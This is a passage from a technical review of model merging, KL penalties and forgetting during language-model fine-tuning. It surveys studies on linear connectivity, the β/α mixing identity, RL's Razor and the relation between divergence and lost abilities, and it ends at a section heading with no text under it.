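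Connectivity depends on shared training. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, varying only the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them. For all but the smallest network, error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when the pairs shared enough of their early training before splitting. ResNet-20 needed to share the first 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 needed to share the first 20%.

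Independently trained networks average badly partly because they arrange their neurons differently. Crisostomi explains that the neurons in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements, so averaging two networks position by position mixes unrelated neurons. Fine-tuned models average well partly, according to Crisostomi, because they inherit their base model's arrangement. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) supports this explanation. Li learned transformations that aligned the weights of independently trained language models without changing their behaviour, and then found almost no barrier between the models on Wikipedia text.

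In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained image classifier twice on the same new data. They repeated this with datasets ranging from photographs and quick drawings to chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, but they did find barriers between pairs trained from random weights, even when both models in a pair started from the same weights. On the photographs, the fine-tuned models were 193 units apart in weight space, compared with 815 for the models trained from random weights.

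### Long or aggressive training

The further fine-tuning moves the weights, the weaker these arguments become. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a bound on the merging error that loosens as the distance between the models grows. No one can yet predict the distance at which merging will fail. Rame and colleagues call linear connectivity a working hypothesis because it has no full theoretical guarantee, and they cite earlier reports of failures in text classification. *MERGETUNE* (2026) describes high barriers between original and fine-tuned vision-language models, the type of model on which WiSE-FT worked. It uses further training to find weights that connect to both models.

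Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, studied overtraining in Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained five specialists, in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety, for up to five times the number of steps that minimised validation loss. At that point, a plain average of the five had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, and up to 45 on single subjects such as mathematics. The loss barriers between pairs of specialists had also grown, but the loss between two specialists never rose more than 0.35 above the mean of their own losses. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy more to noise in the overtrained weights than to barriers. TIES, which removes some of that noise, worked best with overtrained specialists.

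Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about merging with a base model. It averaged five models trained on different subjects, so each contributed only a fifth. The models were also trained with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the full set. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that this kept the barriers low, so full fine-tuning might produce higher ones.

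A high learning rate can sometimes help merging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, found that merging works best at a moderate level of training noise, which increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. Image classifiers trained at a rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points from merging, compared with 0.2 points for those trained at 0.01, although both kinds scored about 75% on their own. When the rate was too high, merging failed. Most of these networks were small and had no pretraining, so the best rate for fine-tuning a large language model before merging is still unknown.

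### The feature-diversity explanation

Connectivity explains why a merged model need not be worse than a mixture of its endpoints, but not how the merged CLIP model beat both endpoints.

Merging is easiest to analyse when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The model's scores are then linear in the changed weights, so averaging the weights averages the scores exactly. When Wortsman and colleagues merged such a model with the original at α = 0.5, mean accuracy on the five other datasets rose from 72.6% to 75.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.5 points. They found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the original more confident on the other data (they measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores). When the two models disagree, averaging their scores tends to give the more confident model's answer. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the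 original model scores "lemon" at 6 and "tennis ball" at 2, while the fine-tuned model scores them at 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the merged model answers correctly.

Lin and colleagues propose a more general explanation based on the features each model uses. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from n weak features, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its fur, and each feature misleads it with probability p. The evidence for the right class grows in proportion to n, but the random error grows only with √n, so reliability grows with √n. Averaging two models that do the same task with entirely different features produces a model that uses 2n features, which multiplies reliability by √2, or about 1.41. If both models use the same features, averaging doesn't improve reliability.

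The benefit also depends on how similar the tasks are. In the theory, if two tasks share no classes, features learned for one don't help with the other, and averaging leaves accuracy on both unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore expected the largest gains in a network's early layers, where different tasks share basic features such as representations of words. To check, they split the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, into three blocks and averaged one block at a time with its weights from before RLHF. Averaging the earliest block improved both the reward and the scores on older tasks.

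The formal result is for a linear classifier with a single layer of features, each either fully used or ignored, which is much simpler than a language model. It assumes that the features are equally weak and orthogonal, and that the noise is small. The theory also covers only equal averages and assumes that merging with an unrelated task does not hurt performance. In real models, lowering α far enough reduces performance on the new task. The theory can therefore suggest why an average sometimes outperforms both endpoints, but it cannot predict the trade-off curve or the best α. The layer experiment is better evidence, although it does not show directly that the two models relied on different features.

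### Choosing α by measurement

Averaging shrinks useful and harmful changes alike, but supporters of merging argue that developers can still take behaviour into account because they choose α by testing the merged models. Those tests can include anything measurable, even human ratings of long conversations.

Testing different values of α shows how much of the change from fine-tuning to keep, but α scales the whole change. Suppose training on contracts teaches a model to draft clauses and also to answer every question in legal jargon. If both tendencies strengthen together as α rises, no value of α gives the drafting skill without the jargon. A separate α for each layer would help only if the two depended on different layers.

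Merging shrinks the changes that damaged untested abilities, but the developer cannot tell whether it shrinks them enough, and tuning more merging ratios on a narrow test can make the damage worse. Lin and colleagues tried AdaMerging, an existing method that sets a separate ratio for each layer, and tuned all 26 ratios on reading comprehension. The merged model did badly at common-sense questions. Their own three-block method sets its ratios without old-task data, so it avoids overfitting to one old task, but developers still need tests to see what the model has kept.

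Average scores can also mislead developers about the abilities they do test. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that these scores can hide gains on some examples and losses on others. A merged model could match its base at 70% on a coding benchmark while failing some problems that the base solved and solving others that the base failed. To detect this, developers have to compare the two models' answers to each problem, at every α they are considering.

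## When merging and the penalty give the same model

A developer sets β before training and α afterwards, but under ideal conditions the two settings can produce the same model. If reinforcement learning has reached the exact optimum at penalty strength β, mixing the trained model's probabilities with the reference's gives the model that training would have produced with a stronger penalty, β/α. At α = 0.5, mixing has the same effect as doubling β and training again. Merging averages weights instead of probabilities, so it has this effect only if the probabilities respond to the weights in a simple enough way.

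### The β/α identity

Let π_RL be the trained model. To mix it with the reference, average the two log probabilities of each answer, giving π_RL a share of α, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as multiplying π_ref^(1−α) by π_RL^α and normalising. Substituting the optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, for π_RL gives

π_ref^(1−α) · π_RL^α = π_ref^(1−α) · [ π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z ]^α

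= π_ref · exp(αr/β) / Z^α

∝ π_ref · exp( r / (β/α) )

Z^α is the same for every answer, so normalising removes it and leaves the optimum at penalty strength β/α. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this identity in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and used it to try out values of β without retraining.

In the earlier example, the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, and training at β = 0.5 raises this to 65%. The table shows the effect of mixing on that trained model.

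| α | Equivalent β | Success rate | Share of the gain | Reverse KL | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.29 | 20% | 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 46% | 0.11 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 73% | 0.26 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 163% | 1.27 | 267% |

At α = 0.5, the mixture keeps 46% of the gain with 23% of the divergence. A new training run at β = 1 would get exactly the same result. Near the reference, the gain grows roughly in proportion to α and the divergence roughly in proportion to α², whether the developer mixes weights or retrains with a different penalty. Mixing saves a training run but doesn't improve the trade-off between gain and divergence. The last row is an extrapolation past the trained model, equivalent to a weaker penalty.

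### From probabilities to weights

The identity applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time. Software therefore mixes next-token probabilities, which gives a slightly different result. Suppose the reference model starts an answer with X or Y equally often. It stops after Y, but continues after X with 1 or 2, again equally often. The reward multiplies the weight of X1 by 16, so the trained model gives it a probability of 84%. At α = 0.5, mixing whole answers gives X1 57%, while mixing token by token gives it 60%.

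Mixing token probabilities this way is the same as averaging the logits, the token scores that the network converts to probabilities. Averaging the weights has the same effect if the logits change linearly with the weights along the line between the two models. They nearly do for small updates, because the error term in the earlier expansion shrinks with the square of the distance. Merging then gives approximately the same model as training with a larger β.

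Reinforcement learning with checkable answers may stay close to linear even when the updates are not tiny. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted straight lines to the path of each weight over training and to the log probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers. In their main run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7 (1 is a perfect line), and the R² values for the log probabilities clustered around 0.8. The pattern held for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, so small updates are not the main cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the reward, which averages out except along a few persistent directions.

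If weights and log probabilities both move in nearly straight lines during training, a merged model should resemble an earlier checkpoint of the same run. Wang and colleagues also extrapolated, extending the line from the starting weights through the weights at step 300. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at α = 3, where step 900 would have been, and then fell.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same model, the R² of the weights was only about 0.4. Merging could still work after SFT, because the R² describes the path the weights took during training, while merging uses only the weights at the start and end. The logits could vary smoothly along the straight line between those two points.

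### What breaks the match

Large updates can take models out of the region where averaging their weights works. *LEMUR*, a 2026 paper on learning from several people's preferences, reports such a failure in small networks that control a simulated running robot. The paper trained two networks from the same starting weights, with rewards learned from simulated teachers that weighted two objectives 60:40 and 40:60. Although these weightings were similar, averaging the two networks did not produce an adequate compromise. Both networks learned their task from reinforcement learning alone, without the broad pretraining that seems to keep fine-tuned language models linearly connected.

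Mixing can also give a different model from retraining at a higher β if the original training stopped short of the optimum. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the fact that any trained model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β · log(π_RL/π_ref). Mixing at α gives the optimum at β/α for this implied reward, which may not be the reward the developer wrote. For example, a half-trained model might have become better at mathematics but also picked up a habit of writing long answers, which the developer's reward does not favour. The implied reward then favours length. Mixing scales down both the habit and the improvement in mathematics, while a full training run at a higher β would remove the habit.

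Merging and the penalty also give different models when the network cannot fit the optimum. Dymetman's toy model put almost all the probability on one correct sequence at β = 0.1 but spread it over three at β = 0.2. Mixing the β = 0.1 model with the reference at α = 0.5 would halve its preference for that one sequence on a log scale, but would not recreate the β = 0.2 model.

Common training software also departs from the formula by rescaling rewards. GRPO, for example, divides them by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, so the size of the reward no longer determines how far the model moves. So a developer can't expect to calculate the right α from β and has to measure the result.

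### Merging as a penalty on weight distance

The identity needs a reward, which SFT does not have. There is an exact counterpart for SFT if the penalty is the forward KL. A network that could represent any distribution would minimise cross-entropy + λ · KL(π_ref, π) at

π = (q + λ π_ref) / (1 + λ)

where q is the distribution of the example answers. Plain SFT would end at q, so the penalty produces an ordinary average of the two models' probabilities, with α = 1/(1 + λ). The more usual reverse KL has no such simple solution.

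A penalty on the distance between weights is easier to relate to merging, and the relation holds for any training loss. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, studied a method called Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging, which merges the model with its base at intervals during training and then continues from the merged weights. They compared it with adding (c/2) · ‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss L. With that penalty, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η gives

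θ_next = (1 − ηc) θ + ηc θ0 − η∇L

Taking an unpenalised step at learning rate η′ and then merging with the base gives

θ_next = α θ + (1 − α) θ0 − αη′∇L

Under plain gradient descent, the two updates are identical if α = 1 − ηc and η′ = η/α. For example, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of 100 correspond to merging with α = 0.999 after every step. Most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. Merging after every Adam step is equivalent to weight decay towards θ0, not to the penalty.

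A single merge at the end only roughly approximates the penalty. Suppose the new-task loss for one weight is a parabola with curvature a and its minimum at θ, and the penalty has curvature c. The penalised optimum is a merge that keeps a share α = a/(a + c) of the weight's change. With c = 1, a weight with curvature 9 keeps 90% of its change, and one with curvature 0.25 keeps 20%. The penalty keeps more of the changes that matter most to the new task, whereas an ordinary merge keeps the same share of every change.

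With a KL penalty, c has a different value for each weight, because the penalty penalizes changes more when they affect the outputs more. If those values are proportional to the curvatures of the new-task loss, every weight gets the same α, and a single merge reproduces the penalty's result exactly. This proportionality should roughly hold when the penalty uses the same prompts as the training, since the same weights then matter for both. Adding general prompts to the penalty breaks it, so a single α can no longer reproduce the result.

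Rame and colleagues bound how much is lost by using one α for all weights. Their proof is for two quadratic rewards with curvatures that act on each weight separately. A KL penalty is also roughly quadratic close to the base model, so the same algebra applies. Suppose the two objectives count equally and the reward gap between the two models is the same on both. If the objectives' curvatures differ by at most a factor of two for any weight, the best merge falls short of the true optimum by at most 2.8% of that gap. With a factor of ten, the limit is about 17%.

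In practice, averaging at intervals does not behave exactly like the penalty. Kleiman and colleagues trained a small network to recognise even digits and then odd ones. With well-chosen settings, averaging gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than either the squared-distance penalty or a version of that penalty that weights each parameter by its importance to the old task.

Merging repeatedly during training did better than merging once at the end in an experiment by Kleiman and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics and then on law. A single merge at the end lost the mathematics entirely when the law-trained model's share was half or more. Merging in equal shares after each quarter of the law training preserved mathematics about as well as mixing 10% of the old mathematics data into the law data. Both merging methods average the model's weights with those from before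 the law training, but only repeated merging gave the model a chance to relearn law from a point near its base.

### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the identity by mixing logits, with the supervised model from before reinforcement learning as one endpoint. They trained T5-Large, a Google language model, to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1. They then compared mixtures at α from 0.5 to 10 with models trained from scratch at the corresponding strengths, 0.2 to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries, and the mixtures and retrained models won about equally often against the original. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the summary people preferred. The mixtures closely matched the retrained models on this measure at small α, but the gap widened as α increased, so similar win rates did not mean the models were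 the same. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture to image generators, again using output probabilities and the reference as an endpoint, and finds it most stable for α between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights of the chat model Zephyr-7B and its supervised base, instead of their logits. This worked, but with some loss of performance, which is direct evidence that averaging weights does not give the same probabilities as averaging logits.

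A later experiment averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models instead of merging one with the base. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write competition programs with rewards of varying strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only tests with small inputs, while the strictest required it to pass all tests. On hard problems, stricter rewards produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Averaging the models trained with the loosest and strictest rewards in different proportions reproduced this trade-off without a separate training run for each level of strictness.

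For two exact optima with the same reference and β, the identity implies that mixing their probabilities gives the optimum for the average of their rewards. The intermediate rewards used by Zheng and colleagues were not such averages, so the identity does not guarantee their result. They showed that the merged models fall on the same trade-off curve as the trained ones, but the two may solve different problems. When they varied α, including values below 0 and above 1, 47% of the hard problems were solvable at some settings and not at others. The overall solve rate stayed nearly flat for α between −0.5 and 1.5, while at the extremes the models often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

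Hamidieh and colleagues combined several models, each trained on a different reward, to predict the result of training on a combination of those rewards. They raised each model's output probabilities to an exponent and multiplied the results. The reference model's exponent is one minus the sum of the others, so the reference model drops out when the others sum to one. When they combined a model trained for correct mathematics with one trained for answer length, the mixture came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on the combined reward, and within 15 tokens of its average length. For combinations of learned reward models, mixing recovered 78% to 108% of the gain from training.

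When the component models had learned from their own samples, the mixture was also closer in KL to the newly trained model than the reference was, in all 43 combinations. With models trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, this was true in only 13 of 32 cases, even though the mixtures earned similar rewards. All the language models had under 2 billion parameters. For some groups of models, Hamidieh and colleagues also had to scale up the mixture's divergence from the reference, because training had discarded the scale of the rewards.

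Most of these comparisons measure the behaviour that training was meant to change. Hamidieh and colleagues note that they have not tested whether mixing predicts unintended effects, such as changes in unrelated abilities. The identity cannot answer that question, because it holds only on the training prompts, and two models that agree on those prompts can differ in what they have forgotten.

In Zephyr-7B, the two kinds of behaviour responded very differently to β. Preference training at β = 0.1 had reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 36.5 to 12.7. Liu and colleagues' results from mixing logits suggested that doubling β would barely affect its quality as a chat assistant, so they retrained it at β = 0.2. Its mathematics score rose to 30.0, regaining nearly three quarters of the loss, while its chat score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10. Because this was a retrained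 model, the result does not establish that merging at α = 0.5 would have recovered as much.

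## Does divergence on the new task predict what is forgotten?

A KL penalty on contract-law prompts can protect a model's coding ability only if divergence on those prompts predicts how much of that ability the model loses. The main evidence that it does comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that a model's divergence on the new task determines how much it forgets on other tasks.

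### The forgetting curve

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used both SFT and reinforcement learning, varying the learning rate and other settings. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left scores on these tests almost unchanged, while SFT models that learned the new task equally well forgot much more. None of the reinforcement-learning runs used a KL penalty.

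Finding out why required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers built a toy version called ParityMNIST. They first trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network answered the parity question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so it could answer in many different ways and still be perfectly accurate. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

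Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the base network on the parity images, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Each method contributed about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training. The table shows how well a quadratic curve fits when they used other measures of change instead of forward KL.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
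| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

For the language models, the fit with forward KL was looser (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they cannot yet explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities.

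Penalties in reinforcement learning usually use reverse KL, whereas the curve uses forward KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out the same mismatch within *RL's Razor*, whose theory is about reverse KL. In ParityMNIST the two directions predict forgetting almost equally well, so the mismatch may matter little there.

The poor fit for weight changes comes from comparing models whose weights moved in different directions, so it doesn't necessarily count against merging, which shrinks a single model's weight change without changing its direction. As that change shrinks, the distance from the base and the divergence usually fall together. Weight distance could therefore be useful for adjusting a single model, even though it is a poor way to compare methods.

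The most persuasive test in *RL's Razor* changed the training labels. Suppose the base network, shown an image of an even digit, puts 90% probability on even digits, split equally among the five. Training it to answer 0 for every such image gives a reverse KL of log(1/0.18), about 1.71. Removing the odd digits and rescaling the even ones is just as accurate, but the KL is only log(1/0.9), about 0.11. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the accurate answer distribution closest to the base network's for every image and used these distributions as labels for SFT. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. In this toy task, the choice of algorithm affected forgetting only through the answers the network learned.

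### Does on-policy training make both remedies unnecessary?

If reinforcement learning stays close to the base model by itself, developers may need neither a penalty nor merging. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this closeness to where the training data comes from. A model that learns from its own samples can only reweight answers it already gives, while SFT can pull it towards answers it would almost never have written. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the simplest form of reinforcement learning converges to the model that, of all perfectly accurate models, has the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. This is the filtered reference that Dymetman's formula approaches as β goes to zero, but here training reaches it without a penalty. The proof assumes a family of models with a convenient geometry, which neural networks do not generally have.

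Further experiments tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it also trains on wrong answers, making them less likely. On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning with only correct samples caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that contrasted fixed good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and tested them on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on safety. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the arithmetic game, SFT on answers from a larger model raised its score on the game by 25 points but lowered its scores on the other tests by 36 points on average. GRPO raised the game score by 60 points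 and did not lower that average.

This result is a little surprising. SFT minimises the forward KL from a target distribution, and reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL to one. Both directions here are relative to the target, not the reference model. Reverse KL only lightly penalises a model for dropping a whole kind of answer, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves on a line, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model is a single bell curve, reverse KL does cause more forgetting. By the time the model covers 90% of the new task, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

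A language model has many kinds of behaviour, however, so they repeated the simulation with a model made of two bell curves. One already covered the old knowledge, and the other lay between the old knowledge and the new task. Forward KL stretched the second curve towards the new data and took probability from the first, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second curve towards the new data and left the first almost intact. When they moved the new task further away, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

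The simulation may exaggerate the difference between forward and reverse KL. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects to a similar comparison because it fitted forward KL only to new data, but reverse KL to a mixture that included the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues likewise drew their forward-KL samples only from the new task. An SFT run with some old data mixed in could behave quite differently.

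Their experiments with language models are more informative. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO (lowering β from 0.05 to 0) hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Replacing GRPO with a simpler algorithm reduced learning more than it increased forgetting. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on the correct ones.

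Generating the answers only once, before training, was not enough. This counts against the simplest reading of *RL's Razor*, because the base model's own correct answers are samples from the filtered reference, the distribution that did best in ParityMNIST. Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, which probably explains the result. A model can fit so few texts so closely that it moves far from the distribution they came from, even when that distribution is close to the base model.

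Other experiments weaken the claim that on-policy data itself protects a model from forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on either the student's answers or the teacher's, keeping everything else the same. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the answers. At matched learning rates, the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. These results show that on-policy sampling does not protect a model by itself. They do not refute the argument about rewards, because a teacher can pull a student away from its base even on the student's own answers.

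On-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself, has also given more favourable results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on a coding task, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, while a model trained with SFT on the better-informed version's successful answers learned less and forgot more.

Models trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty can still forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had made forgetting look mild by using benchmarks that were too old or too similar. They took models that read images and text and trained them on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models forgot substantially.

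On-policy training also doesn't help when the model never samples the right answer. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a developer who may need to teach the model facts from after its training. The developer then has to use outside text, and limiting drift becomes a problem again.

### Testing the curve on other models

Chen and colleagues also measured the forward KL for their two smallest models. Each cell in the table gives the KL on the new task, followed by the average drop on other tasks, in points. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the base model wrote before training.

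| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
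| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across all the results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO had the smallest divergence and forgot the least in every row, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. The scale of the divergence also differs greatly between tasks, so a developer cannot carry a safe KL value over from one task to another. GRPO reached a KL of 70.6 on arithmetic with no forgetting, while SFT lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge.

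Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the relationship between divergence and forgetting in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, which studies models learning new facts from documents. Their method, a form of context distillation, trains a model to predict a sentence as its frozen copy would after reading the preceding text. They compared it with several kinds of SFT on synthetic news stories and on biomedical documents from the BioASQ dataset. For two models, they correlated the KL on the training documents with forgetting in instruction following and in mathematics. All four correlations were positive on the news stories, from 0.22 to 0.54. On BioASQ, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55.

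Each correlation uses only six trained models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight does. Training on BioASQ also caused less forgetting, so there was less variation to explain. For example, plain SFT on BioASQ left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged. These results therefore don't confirm the curve, but they are only weak evidence against it.

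Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the abilities that had improved most between the raw pretrained model and the finished assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between that earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Even if divergence predicts how much a model forgets, developers need more than a single KL value to predict which abilities it will lose.

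Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best recent support for *RL's Razor* in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method learns which weights to set to zero and changes nothing else. They trained three Llama models on grade-school mathematics using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tracked forward KL and six older benchmarks throughout. Deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights kept the KL at or below 0.05 and the average on the older benchmarks within one point of the base. The largest model learned as much mathematics as it did with full fine-tuning, but the smallest learned less.

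The other training methods drifted further and forgot more. Full fine-tuning reached a KL of 1.5 on the largest model, and its losses across the three models ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 points. Methods that trained small additions or a random subset of weights reached a KL of 0.4 to 1.3 and lost up to 5.4 points. Low divergence went with low forgetting, but the method with the largest divergence did not lose the most. This matches the table from Chen and colleagues, where KL separates the methods that barely drift from the rest but is a poor guide to how much each of the rest forgets relative to the others.

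### Prediction and control

Suppose a model's answers on a new task depend almost entirely on one weight, and an old ability depends on another. A higher learning rate makes training noisier and moves both weights further, so divergence on the new task would predict forgetting very well across learning rates. But a penalty on that divergence would restrain only the first weight, and the model would lose just as much of the old ability. So divergence may predict forgetting well across training methods even when penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting.

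Two results suggest that reducing the divergence helps. In ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues reduced forgetting by training on the accurate labels closest to the base model's predictions, although they changed the data and added no penalty. Liu and colleagues changed the penalty, and Zephyr-7B kept much more of its mathematical ability at the higher β.

Direct tests of the penalty have mostly been less encouraging. The ablation by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence either way, because GRPO caused so little forgetting that a penalty had almost nothing to prevent. Luo and colleagues tested GRPO's penalty on tasks where reinforcement learning did cause forgetting, and found that the penalty slowed learning without reducing the forgetting.

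Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 to SFT on the news stories. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the penalty raised the mathematics score from 23.9 to 36.2, close to the original 37.2, but lowered the score on the new facts from 44.6 to 37.4. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the instruction-following score from 68.1 to 64.9 and also lowered the score on the new facts. In a study of fine-tuning for translation, a penalty on the training inputs also did little to prevent forgetting.

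Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of prompts. They prove a bound on forgetting that uses the forward KL on prompts from the old task:

change in old-task score ≤ B · √( KL(old model, new model) / 2 )

Here B is the range of possible scores, and the KL is measured over whole answers. If answers score 0 or 1, a KL of 0.005 guarantees that the average score drops by at most 5 percentage points, while a KL of 2 guarantees nothing. The bound requires the KL on old-task prompts. The KL on new-task prompts can substitute for it only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough.

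Experiments with old-task data support this explanation. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) penalised forward KL on text from earlier training, or on text the model had generated before fine-tuning. Both versions reduced forgetting more than the alternatives tested, though the next best, ordinary training on the same text, was nearly as effective. Developers who no longer have the original data could therefore still use this kind of penalty.

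A measure that predicts forgetting poorly can still be worth penalising. Luo and colleagues propose penalising changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, a method that requires no old data. It reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried, even though weight distance had been a poor predictor in ParityMNIST.

To test whether divergence on the new task controls forgetting or only predicts it, researchers could fine-tune one base model on one task and limit its drift in several ways: a lower learning rate, a KL penalty on the training prompts, the same penalty on general prompts, and merging. They would vary the strength of each and compare forgetting between models with the same new-task score and the same forward KL on the training prompts. If that KL controls forgetting, these models should all forget roughly the same amount. If it only predicts forgetting, the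 models penalized on the training prompts should forget more than the others. Measuring KL on old prompts as well would show whether those models had drifted more on prompts the penalty didn't cover.

The ParityMNIST runs included GRPO with a penalty of 0.1, but *RL's Razor* does not discuss the penalty's effect separately, and a small image classifier would not be enough to answer the question for language models. The experiment would need several random seeds and new tasks both near to and far from the old abilities. It would also need many more than six models per setting, since reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models.

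## Supervised fine-tuning: the two methods side by side

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty, merging and nine other remedies for forgetting on the same models and translation data. At almost equal translation quality, merging kept more general ability than the penalty, and a third method, elastic weight consolidation, kept more than either. The result is weaker evidence for merging than it looks because the merge, unlike the penalty, used general training data.

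### The translation experiments

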